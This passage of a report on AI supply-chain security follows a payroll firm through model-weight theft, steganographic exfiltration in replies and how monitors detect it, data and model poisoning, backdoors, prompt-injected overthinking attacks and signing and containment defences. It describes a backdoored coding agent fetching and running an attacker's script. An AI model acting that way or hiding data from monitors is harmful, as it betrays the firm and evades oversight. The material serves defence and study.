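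Other cases involve unauthorised use of a hosted model. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that nobody took any weights. Anthropic ended the contractors' access by closing the route the same day it found out, but it could not have cut off access to a stolen copy of the model this way.

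Hacking an AI lab is only a step towards stealing its weights, but it may be getting easier. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude.

The known cases probably understate the problem. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and several national security experts told it that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If a government stole a model and ran it privately, outsiders would see little evidence of the theft.

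### Limiting how much data can leave

Large models have one natural protection, which is their size. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. If a server can send only one megabyte a second, copying them takes

10¹² bytes / 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

During that time, the owner has a chance to notice the transfer and stop it. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025, among more than 100 security measures. Another measure requires two people to approve any access to the weights.

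A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights or by sending parts of them from many servers at once. The table is based on an assumed rate of one megabyte a second per server.

| Bits per weight | Total size | One server | 100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours |
| 4 | 500 GB | 5.8 days | 1.4 hours |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 1.7 days | 24 minutes |

The figure of 1.15 bits comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary compression must produce a model that still runs well, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. The paper's method replaces each small group of weights with the closest entry in a short list of typical groups, then does the same with the remaining error. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds the weights and trains them a little further.

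A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 54.9% on the MMLU exam after this treatment, down from 56.5%. The repair took a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. A model with 7 billion weights fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although Brown and colleagues repaired it with only a twentieth as much text. They suggest that much larger models might shrink a hundredfold or more. They based this estimate on how closely the restored numbers matched the originals, and didn't test whether such a model could still answer questions.

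Splitting the transfer across servers matters even more, so an upload limit has to cover all the servers together. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes capping the total so tightly that even someone who controlled every server couldn't get the weights out. But a popular service has to send a lot of data anyway. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, at about 3,000 bytes a page, the provider sends three terabytes daily, three times the size of the trillion-weight model. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

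### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

A thief who controls the servers can hide the weights in replies to customers, even if those replies are the only data leaving the building. When the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to two possible next words, the tampered server picks the first to send a 0 or the second to send a 1. An accomplice with a customer account collects the replies and recovers the bits, while the text looks normal to everyone else.

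Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take:

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

Here M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives a day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. The estimates below are based on an assumed 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, 200,000 accounts and a share of 10%. With text alone, the theft would take 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days after 32-fold compression. If each account also received one picture a day, it would take 118 days uncompressed and just under four days compressed.

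The chance that a theft lasting T days goes unnoticed is (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection. With p = 0.1%, the text-only theft succeeds 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. These results depend heavily on p, which is a guess, and on 32-fold compression, which leaves only half a bit per weight. Even the small model lost about eight percentage points on MMLU at slightly more than half a bit per weight.

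The owner can look for hidden data by rerunning some of the prompts. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) do this on a separate, trusted server, using the same random seed. Customers can also rerun prompts with the same seed to detect a substituted model. A careful thief can still hide data in the small differences that rounding causes. For a model with 30 billion weights, the researchers calculated that less than 0.5% of the traffic could then carry stolen data, so sending out a terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

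Rinberg and colleagues classify each token separately and leave open how to combine the results over time. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. Over 250 replies, it raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest runs. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the random seed, because that thief used only likely tokens and the rule flags unlikely ones.

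Their own method gathers evidence from whole replies. For each reply, it multiplies a running score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. With q = 5% and λ = 10, a suspicious reply multiplies the score by 10.5 and any other reply halves it. The method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that an honest server ever causes an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts and software stay like those used to set q.

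This check caught every thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. A thief who knows the seed can change only words where a rounding error could plausibly explain the change. On one model, such a thief sent 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection in every run of 250 replies. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take about 260 trillion tokens, giving far more time for evidence to accumulate. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, so the check protects large models much better than it protects passwords and keys.

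### Keeping the weights encrypted until they run

Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside an enclave, which is meant to stop an intruder on the server from reading them. The owner sends encrypted weights, and the owner's key server releases the decryption key only if the enclave's signed statement matches the approved program. A cloud company could then host a model without being able to copy it.

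RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use. Some recent graphics processors support it, and the test with a small Llama model showed little loss of speed. The protection still depends on the chip and on the approved program. If that program has a flaw that lets an outsider read its memory, the flaw remains when the program runs inside the enclave. RAND also lists attacks on the security hardware itself among the physical routes to stealing weights.

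A watermark can help trace a stolen model. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model by changing some of its weights very slightly. If every server's copy had its own label, the owner of a leaked model could tell where and when it was stolen. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and the label survived a short round of fine-tuning. They didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

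### When the weights are already public

RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of a public model, such as Mellum 2, against theft. The payroll firm still has to guard its copy against tampering, because an intruder or a dishonest employee could replace the file on its server with a backdoored version.

The firm's fine-tuned version is secret, and its size offers little protection. Its 12 billion weights take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a thief could copy them in under seven hours at one megabyte a second. If the firm had trained only a 100-megabyte adapter, a thief could copy it in less than two minutes at the same speed and download the rest of the model legally. For a firm like this, strict control over who can open the file matters more than a limit on outgoing data.

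## How can an attacker make a model slow, costly or useless?

Model theft leaves the owner with a working model, but an attack on availability makes the model give everyone worse answers, use more computing power for each answer, or stop answering at all.

### Worse answers for everyone

Indiscriminate poisoning means adding training examples that make a model worse on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters that learn from the mail they receive. The attacker sends spam containing long lists of words that are common in legitimate email. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate messages.

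A backdoor is easier to plant because clean data almost never contain the trigger, so they rarely contradict it. Indiscriminate poison has to overturn what the clean data teach, which usually takes much more of it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe the attacker's problem as

maximise L(V, w*) by choosing P, where w* is the w that minimises L(C + P, w)

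Here C is the clean training data, P the poison, V a separate set of ordinary examples, w the model's weights and L its error. The attacker chooses the poison before the developer trains the model, and so has to predict how the poison will affect training. In the tests below, the poison equalled 3% of the training set.

| Model and task | Accuracy with no poison | With simple false labels | With the best attack |
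|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 99.13% | 99.12% | 98.02% |
| ResNet-18, everyday objects | 94.95% | 94.79% | 89.41% |

The best attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, and it required knowledge of the model and its training data. Lu and colleagues also found that two older attacks became weaker on larger training sets, even with the poison fixed at 3%.

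For a model trained on as much text as Mellum 2, 3% would be about 320 billion tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues used about 420,000 tokens to plant their gibberish backdoor. Nobody has shown that the 3% figure applies to language models, but an outsider would probably find it far harder to damage a language model broadly than to plant a simple backdoor.

Indiscriminate poisoning is also easier to notice. Vassilev and colleagues say developers can usually detect it with standard measures such as accuracy. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes the attack as impractical for someone who supplies a finished model, because the model would fail the buyer's tests. A developer who discovers the damage only after training has still wasted the training run.

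### Pictures and text made to spoil training data

Some people openly publish material that damages models, to stop AI companies from using their work or to make using it more expensive. Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, make small changes to an artist's pictures before the artist posts them. Glaze targets people who fine-tune an image generator on 10 or 20 pictures to copy one artist's style. It shifts the model's internal representation of the pictures towards a different style, so the model learns the wrong one.

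Nightshade applies PoisonFrog's idea to the base model that everyone uses. To poison the word "dog", it alters real, correctly captioned pictures of dogs until an image generator represents them much like cats. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for dogs.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nightshade* that poisoning an image generator is feasible because even a huge dataset has relatively few pictures for any one word. They updated the image generator Stable Diffusion XL with 100,000 clean pictures and 100 poisoned ones. When they then asked for the poisoned subject, a classifier labelled 85% of the results as something else. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled the results for related words such as "puppy" and "husky".

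Damaging the whole model took far more poisoned pictures. The researchers had to attack 250 words with 100 pictures each before images for unrelated requests became noticeably worse. Those 25,000 poisoned pictures were mixed with 100,000 clean ones and made up 20% of the new data.

Unlike in the gibberish experiment, the number of poisoned pictures needed also grew with the amount of clean data, which makes sense because each clean picture of a subject counteracts the poison. When Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, they needed about 2 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones of related subjects. At that rate, an attacker would need about 12,000 poisoned pictures for a dataset with 600,000 pictures of dogs, although this extrapolates well beyond the range they tested.

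The makers argue that artists have few other defences, since AI companies can ignore opt-out lists and instructions to crawlers without consequences. MediaNama (2024) quotes their aim as "not to break models" but to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data. Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty text and code to crawlers, has a more hostile aim. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), people who work in AI development started it to weaken models, and they ask website owners to link to its pages.

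### Does the spoiled material survive cleaning?

General-purpose filters did little against Nightshade in its makers' tests. Discarding the pictures with the highest training loss removed only 47% of the poisoned pictures, along with 10% of the clean ones, and barely weakened the attack. Replacing all the captions with automatically written ones didn't help either, because the captioning program usually still recognised the original subject.

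A filter designed for these tools works much better. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed, a program its researchers developed with two other universities, detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and removed the changes. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), Glaze is vulnerable because its changes follow patterns that recur across pictures.

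A developer may not need a special program to defeat this kind of protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image models with instructions such as "Denoise the image". This defeated six protection schemes, including Mist, which has a similar purpose to Glaze. Artists can't improve the protection on pictures that somebody has already downloaded.

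Nightshade's makers warned from the start that AI companies would probably find ways around it. People have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, but there is no well-documented case of either tool damaging a commercial image generator. The tools may still stop someone who fine-tunes on an artist's pictures without cleaning them. A company that has to clean every picture also pays for the extra computation, which is part of what Nightshade's makers wanted.

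The evidence that spoiled text harms models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found errors in most of Poison Fountain's output, but they didn't test whether training on it makes a model worse. The 14 documents they found in Common Crawl are far too few to cause general damage if indiscriminate poisoning of text needs around 3% of the data. Website owners who only want to keep their text out of training can block the crawlers, as more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do by July 2025.

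### Inputs that use up computing power

An attacker can also make a model use more time or energy while leaving its answers correct. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs designed to maximize the time or energy a model uses. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of both.

Some inputs take more energy or time to process than others, for two main reasons. Many values inside a neural network are normally zero, and some processors save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros uses more energy. The number of steps a language model takes also varies. A string of rare characters may split into many more tokens than an ordinary word, and a longer reply takes more steps to write.

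According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues made language models use about 30 times as much energy and time when the attackers had access to the weights. With only black-box access to a commercial translation service, they raised the response time for one input from about a millisecond to several seconds.

Someone who trains a model for a customer can make it slow on every input. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) did this in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* by altering a few of the training updates, which cancelled nearly all the time and energy saved by hardware that skips multiplications by zero. A buyer who tested only the model's accuracy could miss the attack, so tests should also measure speed and energy use. The danger is smaller for language models on common graphics processors, which mostly don't skip these multiplications.

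### Making a reasoning model overthink

Reasoning models are more exposed because they decide how much reasoning to write before they answer. They sometimes write far too much even without an attack. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they may reason at length even about 2 + 3, and *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which models repeated the same reasoning when a question lacked a necessary fact.

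An attacker can provoke this in several ways:

- Someone with an open model's weights can search for a string of tokens that makes the model keep changing its approach. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025), such strings also worked on commercial models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini.
- Someone who supplies a model can plant a backdoor that keeps it reasoning. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that makes words such as "Wait" and "But" likely after each sentence, so the model never finishes. If a cloud company unknowingly hosts the model, the attacker can send the trigger to tie up its servers.
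- Someone who can edit a page or document that the model will read can hide extra work in it. *CODE* (2026) does this with contradictory documents in a collection that the model searches.

Kumar and colleagues measured an attack of the last kind in *OverThink* (2025). They used a form of prompt injection, inserting difficult planning problems into web text that a model would consult for an unrelated question. The model solved the hidden problem and then answered the user correctly, so a user who checked only the answer would see nothing wrong. The largest increases in reasoning tokens were 18-fold on one set of questions and 46-fold on another. The models tested, which included o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are now old.

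The customer usually pays for the extra tokens. The added cost per day is

N × s × r × (k − 1) × c

where N is the number of requests, s the share that the attack affects, r the normal number of reasoning tokens, k the factor by which they increase and c the price per token. Suppose the payroll firm sends 10,000 requests a day, each needs 1,000 reasoning tokens, and a million tokens cost $10. The reasoning normally costs $100 a day. If 5% of requests involve a page with a hidden problem and k is 46, the attack adds

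10,000 × 0.05 × 1,000 × 45 × $0.00001 = $225 a day

or about $6,750 a month. At 100 tokens a second, the programmers who made those requests would also wait nearly eight minutes instead of ten seconds.

### No service at all

Attackers can shut down a hosted model with an ordinary flood of traffic. On 8 November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had repeated outages. OpenAI attributed them to traffic that looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send requests at once. Businesses that had built products on the API also lost service.

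An attacker can also use up a customer's quota, the amount of service the provider allows it. If the payroll firm's quota is a million tokens a minute, about 1,000 ordinary requests would use it up, but so would 22 requests of 46,000 tokens each. A firm that monitored only the number of requests might not notice anything unusual.

An attacker who steals the firm's API key can use the model directly, without going through the firm's assistant. The attacker uses up the firm's quota, and the firm pays the bill. In 2024, the security company Sysdig estimated that this kind of theft, which it called LLMjacking, could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. If the attacker uses the key for forbidden requests, the provider might also suspend the firm's account. Cancelling the key stops the attacker, but it also stops the firm's own software until someone installs a new key.

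A supplier can cause the same harm without any attacker. In June 2025, the coding-tool company Windsurf said Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Reports at the time said OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf had to find capacity through other companies.

Models add a new security problem because the wording of a single request can greatly change how much computation it takes, so an attacker needs far fewer requests to do the same damage as a flood of ordinary ones. Network security already deals with floods, stolen keys and unreliable suppliers, and bit flips that crash a shared graphics card are mainly a hardware problem.

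### Limits, and what they cost honest users

A limit on tokens per reply is the simplest defence against overthinking. If the payroll firm capped reasoning at 8,000 tokens, the same attack would cost it an extra $35 a day instead of $225. But a programmer whose difficult problem needs 20,000 tokens would get no answer, and the firm would still pay for the 8,000. Different limits for easy and difficult jobs would reduce this problem.

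Providers can try to stop only the useless reasoning. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) criticizes methods that stop early or train models to reason more briefly, because they don't check whether the reasoning has become excessive or repetitive. Its own method looks for signs of such reasoning in the model's attention. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, so the payroll firm could use such a method on Mellum 2 but not on the hosted model.

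A time limit keeps users from waiting on a stuck request. It also cuts off legitimate requests when the service is busy, and users who retry add to the load. The provider may still charge for tokens generated before the cut-off.

Rate limits restrict how much each user can send in a given period. They should count tokens as well as requests, since 22 requests can exhaust the firm's quota. Honest users with large jobs then have to wait, and an attacker with many accounts can stay under the limit on each one. A cap on total spending protects the budget, but an attacker can shut down the assistant for everyone by using up the money. An alert well below the cap gives staff time to find the cause.

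A fallback model keeps the assistant running when the hosted one fails. Suppose each is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. The failures wouldn't be independent if the firm reached both models through the same router or cloud company.

The payroll firm could fall back on its own copy of Mellum 2, but its programmers would get weaker answers on the hardest jobs, and the firm would have to pay for enough spare computing power to handle their work. It should also send some real work to the fallback regularly. Otherwise it may discover during an outage that the fallback can't use the assistant's tools or doesn't correctly follow instructions written for the other model.

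## What should a buyer of AI components check, and what does each check miss?

The payroll firm can make a series of checks, starting before it chooses a model and continuing for as long as the assistant runs. Each check stops some attacks but misses others, so no single test can establish whether a model is safe.

### Choosing components by their records

A bill of materials for AI, or AIBOM, is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software behind a component. A dataset record describes where the data came from and how its makers cleaned it. Both are most useful after someone discovers a problem. When Pluto Security disclosed the flaw in Transformers in June 2026, a firm with a current inventory could have searched it in minutes for the affected versions. If the data vendor records who wrote each task, the payroll firm can remove a dishonest contractor's 200 tasks and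 keep the other 9,800.

Most publishers disclose too little for a buyer to check. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated AI bills of materials from the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The required fields were always complete, but information about limitations and responsible use was often thin or missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models declared their training datasets, and 29.6% named a base model.

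These figures measure what publishers disclose, not how many publishers issue an AIBOM or how many buyers read one. *AIBoMGen* (2026) says these inventories are not widely adopted and attributes this to low awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping the inventories up to date.

Even a complete inventory doesn't show whether the data was poisoned. An inventory for Mellum 2 would list Common Crawl, for example, but it wouldn't reveal a comment that somebody had planted on one of the pages. A dishonest supplier can also leave a dataset out. According to Erfan and colleagues, the AIBoMGen system makes that harder by recording the datasets during training and signing the result. It would still record a poisoned dataset like any other.

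The firm should also keep the bought tasks on an isolated machine until it has scanned them and compared the contractors' work. The allied guidance suggests training several models on different subsets of the data and looking for differences between them. This could expose poor data but would probably miss a backdoor, because the models would differ mainly on inputs that contain the trigger.

### How a hash and a signature work

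When the firm downloads Mellum 2, it can use a hash to check that the files are the ones JetBrains published. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of that number, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same hash. But a hash on the download page protects mainly against accidental damage, since an attacker who can replace the model there can probably replace the hash too.

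A digital signature ties the hash H to a publisher, because only the publisher holds the private key:

signature = Sign(private key, H)

Verify(public key, H, signature) = valid or invalid

A model usually consists of many files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign them together, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF):

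1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file, including configuration files and the chat template as well as the weights.
2. It puts all the hashes in one list.
3. It signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The buyer's program checks the signature, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the list.

If an attacker changes one word of the chat template, the template's hash no longer matches the one on the list. If the attacker also updates the list to match, the list's signature becomes invalid.

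Publishers can sign models with their own keys, company certificates or Sigstore, an open signing system that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an online identity and records each signing in a public log. The buyer then has to specify whose identity it expects, because someone who uploads a model under a name resembling the real developer's can also give it a valid signature.

The signature also has to cover every file that affects the output. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) split an attack between a configuration file and a wrapper, the small program that prepares prompts and formats replies. The weights were unchanged, so a signature over them missed the attack, but signing and verifying the whole bundle stopped it. The attack needs a secret key in the victim's settings, which makes it hard to use against a stranger, but a weights-only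 signature would also miss simpler changes to a template.

A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since signing, but not that they are harmless. If Mellum 2 had learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages, JetBrains would sign the model without knowing the backdoor was there.

Some large publishers now sign models. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, in which models were signed automatically as people uploaded them. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the signing experimental. These examples don't show what share of downloaded models are signed, or how many buyers verify the signatures.

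### Pinning a version and checking it at loading

Downloading from a repository by name normally fetches whatever its owner uploaded last. A buyer can instead pin a version, so the software accepts only one exact copy, identified by its hash. The attacker who published GGUF models with a hidden trojan changed their chat templates days later to tell users to run it. A buyer who had pinned the first version would not have received the new template, but would still have had the inactive trojan.

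Pinning a model's hash also catches substitutions that a signature check misses. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an old release keeps its valid signature. An attacker who controls the storage can therefore substitute an earlier version with a known weakness, or a different model from the same publisher.

But pinned software doesn't receive security fixes automatically. Someone has to test each update and move the pin, and a firm that pins a malicious version will keep it. No reliable count exists of how many buyers pin their models.

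The check also has to happen on the machine that runs the model. A programmer might verify Mellum 2 on a laptop while the firm's servers download a fresh copy every time they start. Kliukovkin measured how much time checking a download adds, using 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1%. Reading the file again afterwards added 53%, increasing the total from 37 minutes to 57.

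The server should refuse to start if the signature is missing, because someone who can alter the stored model can also delete its signature. An attacker could then keep the service offline by deleting the signature, but that is usually better than running a tampered model. Kliukovkin proposed such a check for KServe, an open-source platform for running models, but it was still under review in July 2026, and verification at this stage remained manual. A check at loading also misses later changes, such as bit flips in memory.

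### Who vouches for a compressed copy?

If a volunteer compressed Mellum 2, JetBrains' signature doesn't cover the file that the firm would run. The volunteer can sign the compressed file, but that proves only who made it. To check whether the file is a faithful copy, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148, but none recorded everything needed for an exact rebuild. Only 19 listed the version of the compression software, and none fully described how its publisher had built that software.

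That detail matters because it affects rounding. Suppose a processor that keeps three significant digits computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both steps at once and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.00880. Compression software makes many such calculations when it chooses how to scale each block of weights, so two honest people can produce different files from the same model.

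Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight published files, but could rebuild only one exactly from the information on the model pages. Once they added the correct rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they rebuilt seven of the eight on an ordinary PC processor. The setting that makes different machines agree had no measurable effect on quality in their test. The publisher also has to supply the calibration file, because recomputing it from the same text changed 141 of 335 tensors in the compressed model.

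Accepting small differences instead of an exact match would be risky. In tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 24 million weights in Mellum 2, could pass as rounding error. A targeted change got past the statistical check altogether.

The payroll firm can avoid the problem by compressing JetBrains' signed weights itself, which removes the volunteer from the supply chain. Neither this nor an exact rebuild stops an attacker who designed the original weights to misbehave after compression, because the compression is done correctly and the rebuilt file matches.

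### Containing a model that may have a backdoor

Before anyone uses the assistant, the firm should load it from a safe file format, on a machine that stores no passwords, with custom code switched off. It should then test the compressed and fine-tuned version that its programmers will run. A trigger scanner adds some evidence, but a clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor.

The agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored show why the firm needs a further defence. The backdoor survived all the clean training and left ordinary test scores unchanged. But the agent still had to issue a command before it could do any damage, and a defender can block a command without knowing the trigger. Suppose the firm's assistant has that backdoor and tries to download and run an attacker's script. Three measures could limit the harm:

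- Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its job requires. The agent can change the code it is working on but can't open the salary database or read cloud passwords.
- Isolation means running the agent on a temporary virtual machine that can connect only to approved addresses. The download fails unless the attacker's server is one of them.
- Action review means that a person or a program checks risky commands before they run. An instruction to fetch an unknown script and execute it should stand out.

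Hu and colleagues recommend these measures but didn't test them against their own backdoor. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on malicious routers, where a command filter worked only against attackers who didn't know about it.

Containment also misses harm that looks like the agent's normal work. A coding agent must be allowed to write code, so it can write insecure code, which only a later review or security test might catch. Stolen data can leave through an approved address. The ARTEX attack, for example, sent passwords to Hugging Face, which could have been an approved address.

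The biggest burden is on people's time. Suppose 50 programmers each use an agent that runs 300 commands a day, and reading one command takes 20 seconds.

| Commands that need approval | Time per programmer per day | Time for the whole firm per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 100 minutes | 83 hours |
| The riskiest 10% | 10 minutes | 8.3 hours |

Reviewing everything is impractical, and people who approve hundreds of harmless commands tend to stop reading them. Many switch approval off, as in most of the Codex sessions that the decoy relays exposed. Isolation needs less attention once it is working, but the agent can't install a new library or read online documentation until someone adds the address to the list of allowed sites.

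The same limits should apply when the assistant acts on replies from the hosted model, whose weights the firm can't test. Substitution audits may show that the provider or router is serving a different model, but either one can still read the prompts, so the firm also has to keep salary records and passwords out of them.

### Two sets of advice

The allied guidance recommends most of these checks, including bills of materials, signatures, safe file formats and restricted access. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends them too.

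Both documents cover organisations that develop AI as well as those that buy it, but the Coalition's paper goes into more detail about protecting the training process. It recommends signing the copies of the model that a developer saves during training, requiring two people to review changes to the model's code, and recording how much each data source contributes. It gives more attention to the application around the model, including search databases, cached replies and tools. It proposes recording which system functions a model's software normally calls and raising an alarm when the software suddenly opens a file or a network connection. The Coalition also advises limiting models to read-only functions where possible, though a coding agent with this restriction couldn't fix a program.

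Neither document reports tests of its recommendations. The allied agencies are more open about the limits, warning that a hash can't reveal changes made before publication and that it can be hard to verify how well security tools work. The Coalition's tables match threats with defences but mostly omit what gets past each defence.

The allied agencies suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt possible tampering. This can weaken some attacks, but researchers have built models in which each of these changes activates the malicious behaviour. A firm that follows this advice should retest the model afterwards.

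### What EU law requires

Both documents are voluntary. The EU AI Act creates legal duties, but they cover only some systems and companies. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of the training data
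- model poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of pretrained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model fail
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. The article doesn't require a signature, an AIBOM or a backdoor scan, and the words "where appropriate" give the provider considerable discretion.

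These requirements do not yet apply. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The payroll firm's coding assistant is very unlikely to count as high-risk. If the firm sold software that recommended promotions or dismissals, that software probably would, and the firm would be its provider even if others had made the model. The firm would then need written agreements with its suppliers to give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are largely exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

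A separate duty already applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per active weight per token, which for Mellum 2 gives

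6 × 2.5 billion × 10.6 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^23

or about a sixtieth of the threshold. The duty is therefore much more likely to cover the firm's hosted model than the one it downloaded.

### Which attacks have a tested check?

The table lists the most useful check for each attack. "No tested check" means that none of the experiments described so far tested a defence against that attack in the form the buyer would face.

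| Attack | Most useful check | Evidence that it works | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule in pretraining data, written as ordinary prose | Data records and filters | No tested check | Most well-written poison |
| Correct-looking poison in bought tasks | Comparing contractors' work | No tested check | Patterns nobody thinks to count |
| Backdoor in downloaded weights | Trigger scanner | Found 36 of 41 models with the same backdoor | Other triggers and behaviours |
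| Backdoor in a hosted model | Containment | No tested check | Harm within the agent's permissions |
| Bad behaviour that appears after compression | Testing the compressed model | Exposed insecure code that needed no trigger | Behaviour that also needs a trigger |
| Tampering by whoever compressed the model | Exact rebuild | Matched 7 of 8 files, with extra information | Malicious original weights |
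| Files or templates changed after publication | Signature over all files, and a pinned hash | Stopped a split attack on a wrapper and settings | Anything harmful before signing |
| Malicious code in a model file | Safe format, no custom code, isolation | A restricted loader blocks known malicious pickle files | New flaws in the loading software |
| Router that alters commands | Command filter | Blocked 1,000 of 1,000 test attacks | Attackers who know the filter |
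| Cheaper model under the same name | Statistical audit | Caught most unrelated substitutes | Close relatives and compressed versions |
| Agent that obeys an unknown backdoor | Least privilege, isolation and action review | No tested check | Harm that looks like normal work |
| Theft of the firm's fine-tuned weights | Strict control of file access | No tested check for a model this small | Insiders with permission |
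| Hidden problems that cause overthinking | Token and spending limits | Limits the bill by design | Delays, and difficult jobs cut short |
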